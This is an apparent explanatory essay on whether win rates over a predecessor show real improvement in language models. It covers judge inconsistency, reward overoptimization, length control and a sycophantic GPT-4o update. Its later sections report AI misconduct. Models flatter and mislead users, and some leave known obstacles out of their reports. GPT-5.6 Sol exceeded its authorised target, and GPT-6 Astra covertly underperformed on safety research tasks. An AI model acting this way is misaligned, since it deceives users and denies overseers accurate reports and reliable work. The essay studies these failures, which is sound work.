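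The order of the answers caused some of the contradictions. Judging each pair in both orders reduced them for stronger judges but did not eliminate them. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most when all three models were similar in quality. This concerns developers because successive versions of one model are often closer in quality than models from different companies.

The contradictions largely cancelled out over the full set of instructions. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models and found no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A overall when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders. They found a few such cases when it judged each pair only once, in random order. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent.

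These results concern single answers from finished models of widely varying strength. They suggest that a good judge's inconsistency is unlikely to cause large cycles, but they do not rule out cycles like the one between A, B and C, which can occur even when the judge is consistent.

### Preference models with a cyclic part

A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent a cycle among responses, so developers cannot use it to find out whether their data contain any. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent each response with two or more numbers instead of a single reward. With two numbers, each response is a point on a plane, and the preference between two responses depends on the angle from one to the other. Rock, paper and scissors can therefore be spaced equally around a circle, each beating one neighbour and losing to the other. On test data with circular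 preferences, this model predicted almost every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

Placing everything on circles makes it harder to represent a response that is simply better than the rest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles leave no room for a response that beats every member. Their hybrid model therefore follows Balduzzi and colleagues' split and adds an ordinary reward:

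$$\text{log-odds that } y \text{ beats } y' = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{v(y)^{\top} M\, v(y')}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

Here $v(y)$ is the response's position, and $M$ is a matrix for which swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the result. A response with a high enough reward can beat every member of any cycle.

The hybrid scored only slightly higher than its rivals on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers. Built on a 2-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best purely circular version and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 71.0%, and both rivals scored 70.1%. The clearest evidence that the hybrid can learn cycles came from artificial data, in which the researchers had combined several quality ratings to create circular preferences.

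The small gains are only weak evidence that cycles are a minor part of real preferences, because a test with a correct choice in every question has little room for cycles. The separation of cyclic preferences from ordinary differences in quality is also imperfect. The positions in the cyclic part should average to zero, but in a trained model they did not, which suggests that this part also included some ordinary differences in quality.

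Huang, Li and colleagues also used the split to guide self-play training. The first round uses only the transitive part, and later rounds gradually add the cyclic part. The best length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval was 44.8% with this method, compared with 43.0% when both parts were used in full from the start. A developer could use the same split to check how much of a new version's predicted win comes from a higher $r$.

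### A decline is not a cycle

These training runs show plateaus and declines, but none demonstrates a cycle. To demonstrate one, a researcher would have to show, using the same judge and prompts throughout, that version 2 beats version 1, version 3 beats version 2, and version 1 beats version 3. Yuan and colleagues' results are evidence against a cycle, as are PairRM's verdicts on the Mistral models. DICE's third-round drop was measured against GPT-4 Turbo, so it does not show how DICE's versions would fare against one another.

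Short runs are also unlikely to reveal cycles. In the first few rounds, a weak model usually has a lot of room to improve, and that improvement would hide a small cyclic effect. Cycles should be easier to find once progress slows, but win rates are then close to 50%. Detecting a true win rate of 5/9 in 80% of tests takes about 635 independent comparisons for each pair of versions, or some 1,900 for a cycle of three. A developer who can't run that many can at least test each new version against one from several rounds earlier, which takes no more comparisons than another test against the predecessor.

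## Whether the judge's preference tracks quality

A series of wins can amount to cumulative improvement by one judge's standard and still leave users worse off if that judge prefers worse answers. Across the predecessor's responses, the reward model's score, the judge's score and true quality are usually correlated. Training then makes responses with high reward-model scores more likely, including those the reward model overrates, and the three begin to diverge.

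### A 97% win rate with no gain in quality

Suppose the predecessor's responses vary in accuracy $a$ and agreeableness $s$, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Moderate agreeableness improves an answer, but curt and fawning answers both do harm. The reward model misses this harm, and the judge notices half of it:

$$\text{reward model} = a + s, \qquad \text{judge} = a + s - \tfrac14 s^2, \qquad \text{true quality} = a + s - \tfrac12 s^2$$

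Over the predecessor's responses, the correlation with true quality is 0.89 for the reward model's score and 0.98 for the judge's. An exact tilt by the reward model's score raises the averages of $a$ and $s$ by equal amounts. The table shows the effect of stronger and stronger tilts, with a judge who always picks the response that scores higher on the judge's own scale:

| KL divergence from predecessor | Gain in reward-model score | Gain in judge's score | Gain in true quality | Win rate |
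|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.75 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | +4 | +3 | +2 | 96% |
| 16 | +8 | +4 | 0 | 97% |
| 36 | +12 | +3 | −6 | 87% |

At a divergence of 16, the new policy wins 97% of comparisons, but its average quality is the same as the predecessor's. At a divergence of 36, it still wins 87%, although a judge who saw true quality would prefer it in only about 13% of comparisons. The high correlations did not indicate this problem because extremely agreeable responses are rare among the predecessor's responses and so hardly affect the correlations.

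### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not observe true quality, so they used a large reward model in its place. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the large model's score:

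$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(p - q\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(p - q \log d)$$

The constants $p$ and $q$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the small reward model. True quality in the table follows the first curve, with $p = 2$ and $q = ½$. The gain falls back to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaked on the first curve, and at about 7.4 times on the second.

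In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan repeated the experiment with different penalties. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the large reward model. Training on the small one without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A penalty on chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL does, raised it to 16.94. The two penalties' scores differ by less than the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the large model's score, which a developer without access to true quality could not do.

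Even the large model was only a stand-in, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit its errors too, given enough optimization.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the reward model's score and true reward over the predecessor's responses. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the gains in the two averages, each divided by its standard deviation over the same responses. When a whole response counts as one action, and the new policy writes only responses that its predecessor could write, the bound is

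$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

The proof splits the standardised reward-model score into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Over the predecessor's responses, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any reward-model gain beyond that amount must come from true reward.

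For the first row of the table, $r$ is 0.894 and the reward-model score rises by 2 points, or 1.41 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence is $e^2 - 1 \approx 6.39$, so

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1.41 - 0.447 \times 2.53}{0.894} \approx 0.32$$

The standard deviation of true quality is 1.58 points, so the guaranteed gain is 0.5 points, compared with an actual gain of 1.5. In the second row, the chi-squared divergence jumps to about 2,980, and the bound allows true quality to fall by 38 points, although it actually rises by 2. The bound stops guaranteeing a gain at a KL divergence of about 1.3, well before the KL divergence of 4 at which true quality peaks.

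The bound guarantees improvement more easily for best-of-n, because best-of-n raises no response's probability by more than a factor of n. For best-of-8, the chi-squared divergence is only 3.27. If reward-model scores follow a normal distribution, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.62.

The bound is hard to use mainly because calculating $r$ requires true rewards. A developer could estimate $r$ from expert ratings of a sample of responses, but the estimate would depend on how well the experts judge quality. Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few responses whose probability has risen enormously can account for most of it. The overall correlation can also mislead. If true rewards and reward model scores are both high on easy prompts and low on hard ones, it will be high even if the reward model can't tell good answers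 from bad ones on the same prompt.

The bound may also be zero or negative for every policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases for every correlation between 0 and 1 in which this happens even though some policy improves both scores. Even a positive bound does not guarantee a win rate above one half, because it applies only to average reward.

### Reward errors that help

A larger error in the reward model does not always mean a worse policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on training. They study policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model step by step towards higher average reward. In their simplest setting, every response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, which determines its probability. During training, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

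$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average, and its probability rises faster if the policy already produces it often. Errors on very unlikely responses are therefore mostly harmless, as are errors that leave a poor response below the average. But if an overrated bad response gets the highest score of all, the policy may converge on it, and even a middling score can delay the discovery of better answers.

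Reward model errors can help when they keep a policy from getting stuck on mediocre answers. In one simulation, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three bad ones −1 each. The starting policy gives the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 45%, so its average reward is 0. With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit at first grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best response's grows at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time and then improves very slowly. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large.

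A win rate over the predecessor would not show the delay. A policy that always gives the mediocre response beats the predecessor's bad responses and ties with its mediocre ones, so its win rate is 0.45 + 0.25 = 70%. That exceeds the handbook's 65% threshold for a strong result, although a policy that always gives the best response would reach 97.5%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train the policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to generate.

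Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training with it. They trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. Accuracy was the share of response pairs that a reward model ranked in the same order as ArmoRM, and the main measure of results was the rise in ArmoRM score. As a further check, a GPT model compared each trained model with its starting version on 500 prompts. The table shows the resulting win rates for three of the reward models.

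| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 86.4% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 61.1% | 96.2% |
| InternLM2 | 82.8% | 70.4% | 0.9% | 62.8% | 19.1% |
| RM-Gemma | 77.8% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 64.2% | 91.9% |

OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 reward models and RM-Gemma the least, yet RM-Gemma produced the higher win rate for three of the four starting models. InternLM2 improved two of the starting models and caused the other two to collapse. Its accuracy was measured on a fixed set of responses, so it was the same for all four and could not have predicted which would collapse.

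Shang and colleagues also tried an adjusted accuracy that ignores misrankings in which the rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the ArmoRM gains better than unadjusted accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. For the Llama 1B model whose win rate fell to 0.9%, the adjusted measure still ranked InternLM2 above four reward models that produced win rates of about 70% or more.

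The GPT judge and ArmoRM agreed on both collapses, so win rate over the predecessor can expose severe overoptimization when the judge is independent of the reward model. They agreed less on how to rank the successful policies. Calculated from the published results, the rank correlation between win rate and ArmoRM gain across the 13 reward models was 0.54 for Llama 3B and 0.83 for OLMo. Some of that disagreement is sampling error, since each win rate has a standard error of about two points.

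### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An independent judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the reward model. A well-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

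The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users can favour agreeable answers in their ratings, and memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

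Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. None of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

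The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said its review process would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early trials, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

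OpenAI published no win rate, so outsiders don't know how often users preferred the update in side-by-side comparisons. The case still shows that real users' approval can mislead a developer. The A/B test was also less independent of training than it seemed, because both used thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

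### Approval without correctness

Experiments can measure the gap between approval and quality when the right answers are known. In an early example, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

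An increase of that size can look like improvement. If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, and the judge accepts 24 percentage points more of the wrong ones after training, overall approval rises by 12 points. Only a check against the correct answers would show that accuracy had not improved.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts, where there may be no single right answer. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. As judges comparing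 two policies, they would probably have favoured the more sycophantic one.

The same risk applies to models that carry out long tasks and then report on their work. According to OpenAI's system card for two models released in November 2026, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. A judge who reads only the report could prefer the model that hides its difficulties. To avoid this, the judge has to check the work itself, which takes longer and often requires an expert.

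### What length control can correct

Evaluators can adjust for a judge's taste for long answers more easily than for sycophancy, because length is easy to measure. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues did so with a statistical model of the judge's choices:

$$\text{log-odds of winning} = \underbrace{\theta}_{\text{general advantage}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta L)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{difficulty of the prompt}}$$

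Here $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, once one answer is much longer than the other, adding more words barely changes the length term. After fitting the model to the judge's verdicts, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and calculates the average chance of winning. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both policies had written answers of equal length.

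Suppose a new policy wins 70% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.85, and the length term accounts for 0.60 of that on every prompt. Removing the length term leaves 0.25, which is a length-controlled win rate of 56%. More than two thirds of the apparent lead over 50% came from length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length adjustment by asking one model to be more concise or more verbose. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena.

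Adjusting for length does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If a policy's explanations are longer because they now include a necessary step, the adjustment may remove part of a real improvement. The method also requires variation in length differences. When nearly all of the new policy's answers are longer than the predecessor's by a similar amount, the length term is almost constant, and an evaluator cannot separate its effect from the new policy's general advantage. Controlling for length also does not correct for flattery, unjustified confidence or attractive formatting. An evaluator could add a term for each, but only after identifying and measuring it.

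### Regressions inside a good average

Even with a good judge, a serious decline on a few prompts can barely change the overall win rate. Suppose a new policy wins 60% of comparisons on 98% of prompts but only 20% on the other 2%. Its overall win rate is 59.2%. With 1,000 comparisons, the 0.8-point difference from 60% is about half the standard error.

Dividing the results into categories helps only if the evaluator knows which categories to check. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons fall into 50 categories of 20 each, and the policy's true win rate is 60% in all of them. By chance alone, the lowest category would show a win rate of about 35%. A category with a real decline might not stand out, so the evaluator would need to collect more comparisons in each category with a low win rate.

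A case at OpenAI shows how narrow a regression can be, although it involved no win rates. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a major improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult or impossible tasks, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when tested without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's researchers later noticed that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling them.

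To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model coding tasks that differed only in whether names, comments and documentation presented them as safety research or as work on making models more capable. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points as training continued. OpenAI did not establish the cause.

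Few users ask for safety research, so ordinary prompts would contain almost no evidence of the problem. Even a test of only safety tasks could miss it, because a more capable successor might still outperform its predecessor on them. OpenAI found the gap by comparing the same model's work on two versions of a task.

A developer that finds a regression still has to weigh it against the gains. OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks but less reliable in describing what it had done and worse at staying within the limits users set. To base the decision on an average of these results, OpenAI would have had to assign each one a weight.

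### Is the judge at fault, or the measure?

Supporters of win rate can reply that most of these failures come from poor judges and unsuitable prompts, and so are not an argument against win rate itself. On this view, a developer who finds that users reward flattery should use better judges, and one who finds a regression in safety research should include more safety research prompts in the test.

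Using expected reward instead of win rate doesn't fix the problem of a bad judge, because a reward model trained on the judge's choices learns the same mistakes. Better judging can help a great deal. People with enough time and the right tools can check claims that a hurried reader would accept, and the GPT judge in Shang and colleagues' experiment identified both ruined models.

Comparisons can also help correct a faulty reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written reward, then collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a trusted reference policy. They lower the reward where it was high for behaviour that people dislike, and train again. On control problems designed to invite reward hacking, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from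 scratch. They did not test it on language models, and it works only if people can recognise the bad behaviour.

The reply is less convincing in the GPT-4o case because the judges in the A/B test were ChatGPT's own users, and the developer could hardly have found people more representative of those it wanted to please. Their approval was a poor guide because some of the harm, such as encouragement to act impulsively, may appear only after the conversation ends. A better judge would have needed to know what happened later or to overrule what users said they liked.

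Replacing a judge also gives only temporary protection if the developer keeps selecting models by the new judge's verdicts. Each selection favours policies that the judge overrates, even if its verdicts are never used in training. Reserving one judge for the final check reduces this pressure, as long as the developer does not respond to a bad result by trying new versions until one passes.

Better judges and prompts cannot solve the problem of averaging. In the two-prompt example, the judge made no mistakes and the prompts were in the right proportions, yet the lopsided policy beat its predecessor 60% of the time while writing much worse letters.

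Anyone who makes this reply also gives up part of the original argument for win rate, which was that preference data alone can support it. To show that one judge is better than another, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as correct answers, expert checks or records of what happened to users. Where developers have that evidence, they can measure improvement directly, and they can use the judge's preference on other tasks.
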